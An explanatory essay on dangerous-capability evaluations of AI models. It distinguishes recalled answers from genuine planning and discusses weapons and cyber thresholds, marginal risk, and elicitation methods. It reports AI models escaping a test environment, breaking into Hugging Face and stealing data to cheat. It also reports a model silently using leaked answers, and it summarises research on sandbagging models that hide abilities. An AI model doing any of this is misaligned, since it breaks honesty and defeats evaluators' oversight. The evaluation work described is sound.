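# Telling memorized recall from multi-step planning in dangerous-capability evaluations

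## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give serious help with a catastrophic harm or cause one itself. Most such tests concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, or AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. Developers run them before releasing a model, and outside groups sometimes run their own. *FUSE* (2026), a recent framework for such testing, lists its forerunners: Shevlane and colleagues' proposal for evaluating extreme risks, Phuong and colleagues' tests of cyber skill and self-proliferation (a model's ability to spread copies of itself), the evaluation group METR's work on autonomous tasks, and the system cards in which developers report on their own models.

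An ordinary benchmark measures whether a model can do a task. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington policy institute CSIS, argues that a dangerous-capability evaluation must measure how much closer the model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. Alignment tests cover the separate question of whether the model behaves as its developers intended. Developers then use the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation to decide whether to add safeguards or hold the model back. Many set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of ability at which they must take one of these steps. The wording of these thresholds varies a good deal, as the next section discusses.

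A score also depends on elicitation, the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out a model's best performance. For example, in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on four sets of planning puzzles when it worked alone and 91.6% inside a framework of supporting agents.

A capability threshold usually concerns situations that were not in the test. If elicitation is good and the model answers correctly, how much the evaluator can infer about those situations depends on how the model reached its answer.

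### Training, testing and the two ways to be right

A language model is a network of simple computing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set those weights. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, much of it text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. An agent is such a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and software that lets it act repeatedly toward a goal.

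During a test, the model's weights normally stay fixed while it produces an answer or a series of actions for a grader to check. But the model may have seen the task in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) lists several ways test material gets into training data: automated collection of benchmark files, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the solutions, fine-tuning sets with similar questions, and deliberate inclusion to raise a score. Researchers call this contamination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most developers do not currently track or disclose it.

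A model can reach a correct answer by recall or by planning. *Recall* means producing an answer, or a sequence of steps, mainly because it or a close copy was in the training data. *Planning* means choosing a sequence of steps by working out, from the situation given in the input, which steps lead to the goal.

The second definition has a formal counterpart in automated planning, a field of computer science. A planning task consists of an initial state, a set of actions that change the state, and a goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gives the example of a truck in Paris and a package bound for London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. Later actions depend on earlier ones, since the package can't be unloaded in London unless it was first loaded onto the truck. This dependence distinguishes a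 plan from a list of independent answers.

### A route across six towns

A smaller example shows the difficulty. Six towns, A to F, are connected by five one-way roads: A to B, B to C, C to F, A to D, and D to E. The goal is to get from A to F. The state is the traveler's current town, and the actions are the roads out of it. Only A–B–C–F works, because the road through D stops at E. At A, both roads look equally good, and the reason to take the one to B is that it leads to F two roads later.

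Suppose the training data includes a puzzle book with this map and its solution. One model prints A–B–C–F because those letters followed the question in the book. Another traces the listed roads back from F to C to B to A, then prints the same answer. The grader gives both full marks and cannot tell from the answers which model worked out the route.

If the road from C to F is replaced with one from E to F, the answer becomes A–D–E–F. The new map has as many towns and roads as the old one, and its only solution is just as long, so it should be no harder. The reciting model still prints A–B–C–F, which uses the removed road, while the computing model gets the new answer right.

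The change has to break the remembered route. If the evaluator had deleted the road from A to D instead, both models would still have answered correctly. One altered map is also not enough, because a model that guessed at A and then followed the road would succeed half the time. With ten such maps, the chance of a perfect score by luck falls to about one in a thousand.

In *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) drew a random graph of ten nodes, enumerated 225,808 smaller graphs contained in it, and trained a network from scratch to find routes. Some test questions listed the connections in one smaller graph, while others gave only a start and an end, so the network had to answer from its weights. Early in training, its routes often used connections that existed in the full graph but were missing from the list in the question, an error the researchers call Path Reuse.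 Later the network learned to keep to the list. When it was given only 0.1% of the training samples, however, the error persisted no matter how long training ran. A network trained on a ten-node graph is very different from a commercial model, but the experiment shows that the same architecture can learn either to reuse memorized connections or to work from the ones in the question, depending on how much varied training data it gets.

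Planning may not be a single ability, either. On the map, checking that a road leads from A to D is one thing, and seeing that D never leads to F is another. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, put 1,040 planning questions to small open models and asked which statistical model best explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best compromise between fit and simplicity gave each model two separate abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and each question two difficulties, b₁ and b₂:

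P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Because the two probabilities multiply, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 0.9 chance on the first part and a 0.3 chance on the second succeeds 27% of the time. The first ability covers single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what follows from it. The second covers what the model can reach and which points every route must pass through. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability but barely changed the second. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the plateau in the second ability may well not hold for frontier models. Still, a test that rewards only sensible individual steps could miss the second ability, which planning also requires.

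### Between recitation and search

The puzzle book and the backward trace are convenient extremes. In verbatim recall, at one end of the range, the model reproduces a stored answer. Further along, it recalls a template and fills in new details. A template still gives the right route if the six towns are renamed after European capitals, but it fails if a road is moved. Further still, the model applies a learned procedure, such as "start at the goal and work back," to roads it has never seen. This already counts as planning because, although the procedure came from training, the steps depend on the roads in the input. At the far end, no stored procedure fits the situation, so the model has to search by trying things and backing out of dead ends.

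Some evidence from inside a model suggests that the gradient from recall to reasoning is real. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire split some of the weights of an open 7-billion-parameter model into components. They ranked the components by how sharply changing each one affects the model's errors, averaged over many texts. Components that many inputs share rank high, while those that serve only a few memorized passages rank low because their effects are small when averaged over many texts. They then removed the low-ranking components in three layers and measured how much of its original performance the model kept.

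| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

One example from Merullo and colleagues is a word problem about sheep in three cities. After the edit, the model set out the same steps in the same words as before and multiplied correctly twice, but then it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit had disrupted a piece of arithmetic without changing the method. The researchers could not say whether that piece was a memorized sum or a narrow calculating mechanism.

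Recall and planning also seem to share parts of the network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) compared the parts a network uses to reproduce memorized noise (training examples with wrong answers) with those it uses to solve new problems. The parts used for new problems appeared to be a subset of those used for memorized noise, so memorization may have built on an existing general mechanism. There is therefore little reason to expect separate modules for recall and planning.

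Most real successes combine recall and planning. When Corrêa and colleagues read the reasoning of Google's Gemini models on newly generated block-stacking puzzles, they often found the well-known textbook strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the target from scratch. The models almost certainly recalled the strategy, but they could not have recalled the moves, because those depend on where each block starts. An agent in a cybersecurity exercise probably does much the same when it recognizes a familiar type of flaw and then has to work out what the flaw makes possible on that network. It would be useful to know how much of the success would remain where the recalled part no longer fitted.

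### Two errors

An evaluator who mistakes recall for planning will overstate what the model can do in new situations. The developer may then restrict a model that would fail at the first unfamiliar obstacle. In one clear case, Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new planning tasks across eight domains, then made a second version of each that kept the logic but replaced every meaningful name with a random string. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the originals and none of the scrambled ones. Since the tasks were new, it cannot have recited their solutions, so its few successes probably relied on familiar words and patterns, which is roughly the template stage. Reddy and Karmakar report a milder effect on a public test of academic knowledge, where the average accuracy of six models fell by 7 percentage points when the questions described things indirectly instead of naming them. This evidence is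 weak because it rests on 100 questions and older models, and an indirect question may just be harder.

The opposite error is to dismiss planning as recall, which understates the model's ability and could lead a developer to release the model without the safeguards it needs. This has been a real risk because a series of influential studies had concluded that language models cannot plan. GPT-5 solved 205 of the same 360 tasks, and 152 after scrambling. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than any of the three specialized planning programs in the comparison, and 231 after scrambling.

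Gemini's written reasoning shows that it partly saw through the disguise, consistently identifying four of the eight domains from their structure alone. But it lost seven tasks in total on those four domains, the same number as on the four it never identified. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, it should have lost fewer tasks on the domains it recognized. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the ability is "not reducible to domain recall," and that seems right. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a smaller model, Gemini-3-flash, averaged about 97% without added tools on puzzle sets that include disguised versions.

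Meaningful names carry information, and a person would also plan worse with a truck called "xq7." GPT-5's loss of a quarter of its successes therefore does not mean that a quarter of them were recall.

### What an evaluator can see

How well evaluators can distinguish recall from planning depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some fine-tuning and partial information about the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). White-box access lets evaluators examine the network's internal activity and its gradients, which show how a small change in each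 weight would alter the output. The paper treats information about the training data separately, ranging from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the data.

| Access | Methods it permits |
|---|---|
| Answers only, with or without written reasoning | Altered and fresh tasks; path-finding on unseen graphs; reading the record of an attempt |
| Token probabilities | Statistical signs that a model has met a test before |
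| Weights | Study of internal activity; edits like the one at Goodfire |
| Training data | Direct search for test questions and solutions; with the weights as well, influence functions, which estimate how much one document shaped an answer |
| Means to retrain | Counterfactual memorization: comparing models that had an example in training with models that did not |

Outside evaluators often have only the access in the first row of the table, and very little time. Charnock and colleagues note that those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had at most a week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days. Developers have every kind of access in the table, but even they mostly cannot do the retraining in the last row at full scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the computing cost of one frontier training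 run at about $500 million, and a retraining experiment needs many runs, so researchers use much smaller models.

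## Deciding whether the threshold depends on planning at all

Telling recall from planning takes time and access that evaluators rarely have to spare, and the distinction doesn't matter for some capability thresholds. A model that can recite accurate instructions for an existing weapon can help someone who could not have put them together alone, even if it did no planning. But when a threshold concerns a weapon that nobody has made before, recall alone is not enough, because there is no finished plan to recite. An evaluator should therefore start by reading the threshold to see whom the model would be helping and whether what they want to make already exists.

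### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model with stricter and looser safeguards) defines the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain existing types of these weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new types, so that a well-funded team could get all the way from design to deployment without recruiting one.

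Accurate recall can meet CB-1, because the definition does not require planning. A science graduate with no experience of the work lacks knowledge that specialists have, and a model that reproduces that knowledge correctly and in a usable order supplies some of it. Planning would make the help better, since real projects go wrong in ways that no manual covers.

Anthropic's automated tests for CB-1 fit this reading. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221 out of 1 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. These scores don't separate what the model recalled from what it worked out, but that hardly matters for CB-1. Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence that the model passes the threshold, but treats it as if it does.

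Contamination is still a problem under CB-1. A high score on a few hundred virology questions is a fair sign that the model could help with many others, but not if it has memorized the ones on the test. The evaluator doesn't need to determine whether the model planned, but does need to check that it is recalling virology in general rather than the test questions and their answers.

Recall alone cannot meet CB-2, because the training data contains no complete plan for a weapon that does not yet exist. A model could recall much of what such a project needs, but someone still has to choose steps for a situation that no document describes, and the team in Anthropic's definition has no specialist to do it. A minor variation on a known agent might count as new while requiring little planning, so an evaluator also needs to decide how different a weapon must be from known ones before CB-2 applies.

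### Testing on unpublished data

Anthropic's automated tests for CB-2 are two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Both use unpublished sequences and objectives, so Anthropic has high confidence that these were not in the model's training data.

In one task, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from an unspecified laboratory measurement. It has to work out how the sequence affects the number, predict the numbers for further sequences, and design new sequences that should score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology.

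Dyno grades prediction and design. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the test sequences. It is 1 when the rankings match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The design score is the true value of the best new sequence. Human participants had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, and it made eight attempts. Its average design score was above the 75th percentile of the human scores, and its average prediction score was above the 90th. One attempt beat the best human and every earlier model at prediction. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 matches the top performers in the US labor market on this kind of task.

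A model could recall general methods for fitting data, as could any of the 57 people, but not how these sequences relate to these numbers. With the biological context removed, it had little to go on except the data. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can work from data it is given. It is weaker evidence about long projects, since the task takes a couple of hours and a weapons program has many stages that depend on one another. Anthropic calls the skill necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences.

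The other task uses the capsid, or protein shell, of AAV, a virus that causes no disease and that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives 1,000 variants of the shell, each with a short insertion, and estimates the probability that each will assemble correctly. It has no internet access and can submit its predictions only once. The score is the chance that a variant that assembles gets a higher estimate than one that does not, so guessing would give 0.5. Anthropic compared the results with a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Mythos 5.1 scored higher, even when it had no protein model or training data to work with.

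Recall could explain more of this success. The model can use the fact that the virus is AAV, and Anthropic expects it to apply published knowledge of how such viruses assemble. The mark Anthropic set tests whether the model's domain knowledge alone can beat ESM-2. Because the variants are unpublished, the model cannot have memorized the answers, but it may have memorized most of the information that makes them easy to guess.

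Another version of the task comes closer to testing whether the model works from its input. In this version, the models could train their own predictor on public data, but some of the data came from a different variety of AAV and could mislead them. Mythos 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, both worked out which variety the data described and tried to correct for the difference.

### What the experts found missing

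Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, though these two tasks alone might make it look like a candidate. It based this decision mainly on reports from people who had worked with the model, generally in a helpful-only version (one without the usual safeguards against harmful requests).

Experts in chemical and biological defense developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its uplift, meaning how much it added to what a person could do without it. The scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model the top rating.

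The main complaint was weak ideation. According to Anthropic, the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered truly new. It also tended to produce the same design however people prompted it. This resembles the model that recited A–B–C–F after a road had closed, although a design can also recur because it is the best one available.

Other complaints concern planning more directly. The model missed how errors compound over a program with many steps, and it produced plans that ignored limits it had been given, such as laboratory space or staff numbers. A plan that requires a laboratory the user doesn't have is a planning failure, even if each step looks expert. These complaints, which came from people reading the plans closely, are probably the most useful evidence in the assessment for telling recall from planning.

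A tabletop exercise gave contrary evidence. Five teams, each with biological training and expertise in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defense against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and one generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agrees. This result is uncomfortably close to what CB-2 describes. However, the exercise had only five teams, the task was defensive and done only on paper, and the specialists noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged.

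### How well the evidence supports the finding

The conclusion that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 seems more likely right than wrong, but it depends heavily on the opinions of three chemists, one of whom disagrees completely with the other two. Another panel could easily have reached a different result. This kind of grading is also slow, which will become a bigger problem if models keep improving and developers have less time to test each one.

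The RNA task may understate what the model can do with a larger token budget. A million tokens of a newer model cost at most $40 at the prices in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), far less than a specialist earns in two or three hours. Anthropic also ran a longer version of the task, with 24 hours of tool use, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but it received the reports and the larger budget together, so we can't tell how much the budget alone would have helped. A higher RNA score would probably not have changed the finding, because Anthropic already counts performance on this task as a strength and bases its decision on the weaknesses that the experts described.

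Independent checking would help more. METR tested Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. For chemical and biological risks, Anthropic had outside partners and graders but reports no independent review of the CB-2 finding itself. Anthropic says it is modestly less confident in the finding because the weaknesses were probably more pronounced in the helpful-only version that the experts used. It has also given Mythos 5.1 stricter biological safeguards than it gave weaker models such as Opus 5, which reduces the harm a mistaken finding could do.

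Anthropic had already become less confident by then. In its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, it judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. By June, it called its CB-2 decision for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

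The November 2026 release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did not change the outcome. In the blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the system card on a larger tabletop exercise, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. However, a team of experts on the relevant viruses wrote the highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model still overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

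Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have met it. He also doubts that the method will detect the decisive improvement in advance. This is a fair objection because "rarely produces novel ideas" can describe a long series of steadily better models, and without a stated cutoff each one can look like a small step from the last.

### OpenAI's thresholds

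OpenAI sets two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as able to open unprecedented ones. As a first guess, recall can matter at High but is not enough at Critical. The detailed wording is in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table sorts OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds by what could meet them, where "either" means that accurate recall might be enough.

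| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic training to make or obtain, and deploy, known kinds of weapon | Either |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace scarce experts in developing new weapons | Planning |
| OpenAI biological and chemical, High | Help novices create known threats, beyond what 2021 tools allowed | Either |
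| OpenAI biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the full production cycle of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | Planning |
| OpenAI cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Either |
| OpenAI cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal | Planning |
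| OpenAI AI self-improvement, High | Help every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, relative to 2024 | Either |
| OpenAI AI self-improvement, Critical | Do research at a superhuman level, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Planning, in practice |
| Anthropic AI research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Planning, in practice |

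One route to the Critical threshold in biology is harder to sort than some others. It covers regulated threats as well as new ones, so the steps might already be in print and the model could recall them. But with no human involved, the model would also have to notice when something had gone wrong and decide what to do about it. Anthropic describes weapons production as prone to failure and full of bottlenecks, so a system that only followed a remembered protocol would be unlikely to finish.

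The High threshold in cybersecurity may or may not depend on planning. A model that remembers many published flaws and tries them against badly maintained systems could remove a bottleneck with very little planning. Running a whole operation on an unfamiliar network also requires planning. An evaluator would have to say which of these the threat model involves before deciding whether recall counts toward the threshold.

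The Critical threshold in cybersecurity is clearer. It involves zero-days, flaws that a system's defenders do not yet know about, so the model cannot have read about the particular flaw in training, though it may recognize the type. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models under test used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. A score that includes stolen solutions does not measure how well the models can do the test's tasks, but the break-in is strong evidence that they could carry out a real attack.

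The following month, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in, met the Critical threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra did meet it, the first of the company's models to do so. The wording of the thresholds may soon change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

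The thresholds for AI research depend partly on results. If a company produces a new generation of models five times as fast, the threshold is met whatever happens inside the model. Anthropic no longer uses its automated research tasks to assess these thresholds, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relies mainly on how the model performs in its staff's daily work, along with measures of how fast its research is moving. Much of the daily work is unlike anything in the training data, so it is hard for a model to do by recall. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its researchers.

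### What recalled public information adds

Where recall can meet a threshold, the evaluator still has to ask how much it adds. Much of what a model recalls is public, so a determined person might have found it anyway. The extra danger that a model creates beyond existing tools is called marginal risk. For one kind of actor and one harmful outcome, it is the difference between two probabilities:

marginal risk = P(success with the model) − P(success with the tools the actor already has)

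The same recalled facts can therefore matter a lot for one person and hardly at all for another. CSIS pictures each actor on a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, training and equipment, and asks which missing rungs the model supplies. A specialist who knows a procedure by heart gains nothing when a model recites it, while a novice may gain a great deal, but only if they have the other resources they need.

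The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before capable chatbots were widely available. This baseline makes the threshold stricter than comparing each new model with those already on the market. Under that comparison, every release would add only a little, and a long series of releases could make a weapon much easier to build without any single model crossing the threshold.

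People who doubt that recall is uplift argue that the main obstacles to building a weapon are materials, equipment and practical skill, which text cannot supply. The best evidence for this view is a laboratory trial with 153 participants, described by CSIS, in which access to AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage procedure. Recalled advice can also contain errors that a novice will not notice. In Anthropic's tests, reviewers found that some dose and yield figures were guesses, and users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often than other users did.

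The opposing argument is that public information is often useless to people who cannot find it, judge it or put it in order. A model that does this work for them in minutes changes what they can do, even if every sentence was already online. In another experiment described by CSIS, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people who had only the internet. The comparison group could search the same public sources, so the difference comes from what the model did with the information. Anthropic's rating scale reflects the same view by giving a point for even a rudimentary synthesis of published work.

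With an odds ratio of 4.7, the success rate rises to about 54% if 20% of people succeed with the internet alone, but only to about 9% if 2% do. An evaluator who wants to know the marginal risk therefore needs the underlying success rates as well as the ratio.

The two results are compatible because one concerns writing a protocol and the other concerns carrying one out. They suggest that organized recall helps with the written work and that, in mid-2025, this help did not clearly extend to laboratory work. However, a trial of 153 people can miss a moderate effect, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. For a threshold like CB-1, it would be reasonable to count recall as uplift wherever difficulty finding and organizing information holds the actor back, and to repeat the laboratory trial with current models before assuming that the physical work is still a barrier.

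## Drawing out ability without teaching the answers

People who want to misuse a model won't give up after one failed prompt, so an evaluator has to try as hard as they would to draw out its abilities. But some ways of raising a score also give the model access to the answer. To separate ability from access to the answer later, an evaluator can start with a run that uses no elicitation methods, add one method at a time, and keep a trace of every attempt (the full record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observations).

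| Method | What it favors | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | Recall and planning alike | Which version of the model ran; refusals, counted separately from wrong answers |
| Examples in the prompt | Mostly recall, by cueing a familiar template | The whole prompt, and what each example shares with the test task |
| Tools | Planning, through feedback on each step | Every command, its output and every file opened |
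| Web access | Finding the answer during the test | Every search and page, and where the answer first appeared |
| Repeated attempts | Recall, planning and guessing | All attempts, including failures, and how the evaluator picked the winner |
| Fine-tuning | Either, depending on the training examples | The examples, their origin, and scores after different numbers of them |

### Removing refusals

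A model that declines harmful requests may score badly on questions it could answer. This is called refusal-based underperformance, and it can be especially misleading in a test of planning. If the model declines one step of a ten-step task, the result looks like a failure of planning. Developers therefore test helpful-only versions, which do not refuse. Removing refusals adds no knowledge of the task, so it should reveal both recall and planning.

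Anthropic found that its human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 and its automated CB-1 tests were prone to this problem, so it took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. It ran the automated CB-2 tests on the final model. Scores that recall could earn and scores that require planning to earn are therefore hard to compare, because they come partly from different versions of the model. Even the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions.

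A model can also hide an ability without refusing, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had a grader model check 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version's CB-1 tests and 300 from Mythos 5.1's cyber tests, and the grader rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This check would probably catch clumsy sandbagging, but skilled sandbagging is harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which hid abilities, and another team try to identify which ones did. One of the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model so well that the second team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

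### Prompts, tools and the web

A prompt meant to reveal an ability can instead supply it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating French words. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is fair, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not.

Many useful prompts fall somewhere between drawing out ability and teaching the answer. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player proves success by submitting a hidden string called a flag. When the models were given public write-ups of the challenges with the flags removed, the average number solved, out of 658, rose from 168 to 217, even though only 150 challenges had a matching write-up.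 The gain was largest in categories where solutions often reuse standard methods. A score obtained this way shows that a model can follow a hint, but not that it can find the route to a solution alone.

Prompting is also noisy. Taylor and colleagues' second team tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, and many of them raised ordinary models' scores at least as much as sandbagging models' scores. Evaluators should therefore include a few irrelevant prompts as controls before drawing strong conclusions from a gain.

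Tools help a model plan because it can try a step, see what happens and revise. They also allow test-time lookup, where the model finds the solution during the test, most obviously through web access. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that web access nearly doubled one agent's score in hacking contests. A model can also look things up offline. Anthropic set coding tasks in which the solution had leaked into the working files, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time, so an evaluator can't rely on the model's closing message to learn where an answer came from.

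Web access is realistic when testing for a threshold like CB-1, since the people it concerns have the web. Anthropic gave its red teamers web search and research tools for this kind of testing. The resulting ratings measure what a person can do with the whole system. A second run without the web would help show how much the model itself contributed.

### Repeated attempts

If a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

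1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The 40% figure is relevant for an attacker who can try ten times and tell when an attempt has worked, as a hacker often can. Someone with ten untested laboratory protocols can't tell which ones work, so they gain much less from the extra nine.

This calculation gives 40% however the model succeeded. The model may recall a solution from its training one time in twenty, pick at random from twenty plausible options, or plan properly but make a mistake in nineteen plans out of twenty.

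Repeated attempts can also undo the protection that altered tasks provide. On the map of six towns, a model that guesses at the first fork has about one chance in a thousand of solving ten altered maps in a row. If it gets ten tries at each map and the evaluator counts only the best one, it solves all ten about 99% of the time.

If a model has an independent 5% chance of solving each task on every attempt, ten attempts per task will solve about 40% of the tasks. But if it always solves five tasks out of a hundred and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 5%. The evaluator should therefore record the success rate for each task, along with the sampling temperature, which controls how much the output varies between attempts. The evaluator should also keep the failed attempts. If the model is planning, it should change course during them in response to what it finds, while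 guesses should vary for no visible reason.

### Fine-tuning can reveal an ability or install one

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on correct demonstrations is still the most widely used way to bring out hidden abilities. Prompting is more convenient because, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out, it lets developers test many abilities with one helpful-only model. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a higher score may reflect something the model has just learned.

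*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) classifies training as elicitation if it makes already accessible behavior more likely, and as creation if it extends what the model can do. The training method doesn't determine which of these happens. Training on good demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced otherwise, while reinforcement learning may only amplify behavior it already had.

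Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models to study elicitation in cases where the hidden ability was already known. They trained a capable model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model didn't restore full performance, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning often worked without demonstrations, but it did poorly on mathematics when the locked model was initially too weak to produce good solutions that could be rewarded.

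In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made a model's hidden ability harder to recover by adding circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when it would use that ability. On open-ended programming tasks, they could recover the ability only by fine-tuning the models on the task or training them not to refuse.

Other experiments raise performance with little or no room to teach answers. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, changed no weights. They set parts of the network's activity to the values seen when the model answers honestly, and this matched fine-tuning on eleven password-locked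 models. However, the method failed on circuit-broken models, and the researchers recorded the honest activity using the password, which an evaluator wouldn't have.

### Telling the two apart

One test is to compare training on a few examples with training on many. A single demonstration contains little information about the other tasks, so a large gain from it suggests that the model already had the ability. In Taylor and colleagues' experiment, one demonstration of the task fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. But it also raised some ordinary models' scores by about 10 percentage points, and it brought most models to nearly 100% in tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. On a set of hacking challenges, one sandbagging model gained about 35 points from a demonstration but only 13 from its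 password. The demonstration may have taught the model something new, or it may have drawn out ability that the password didn't.

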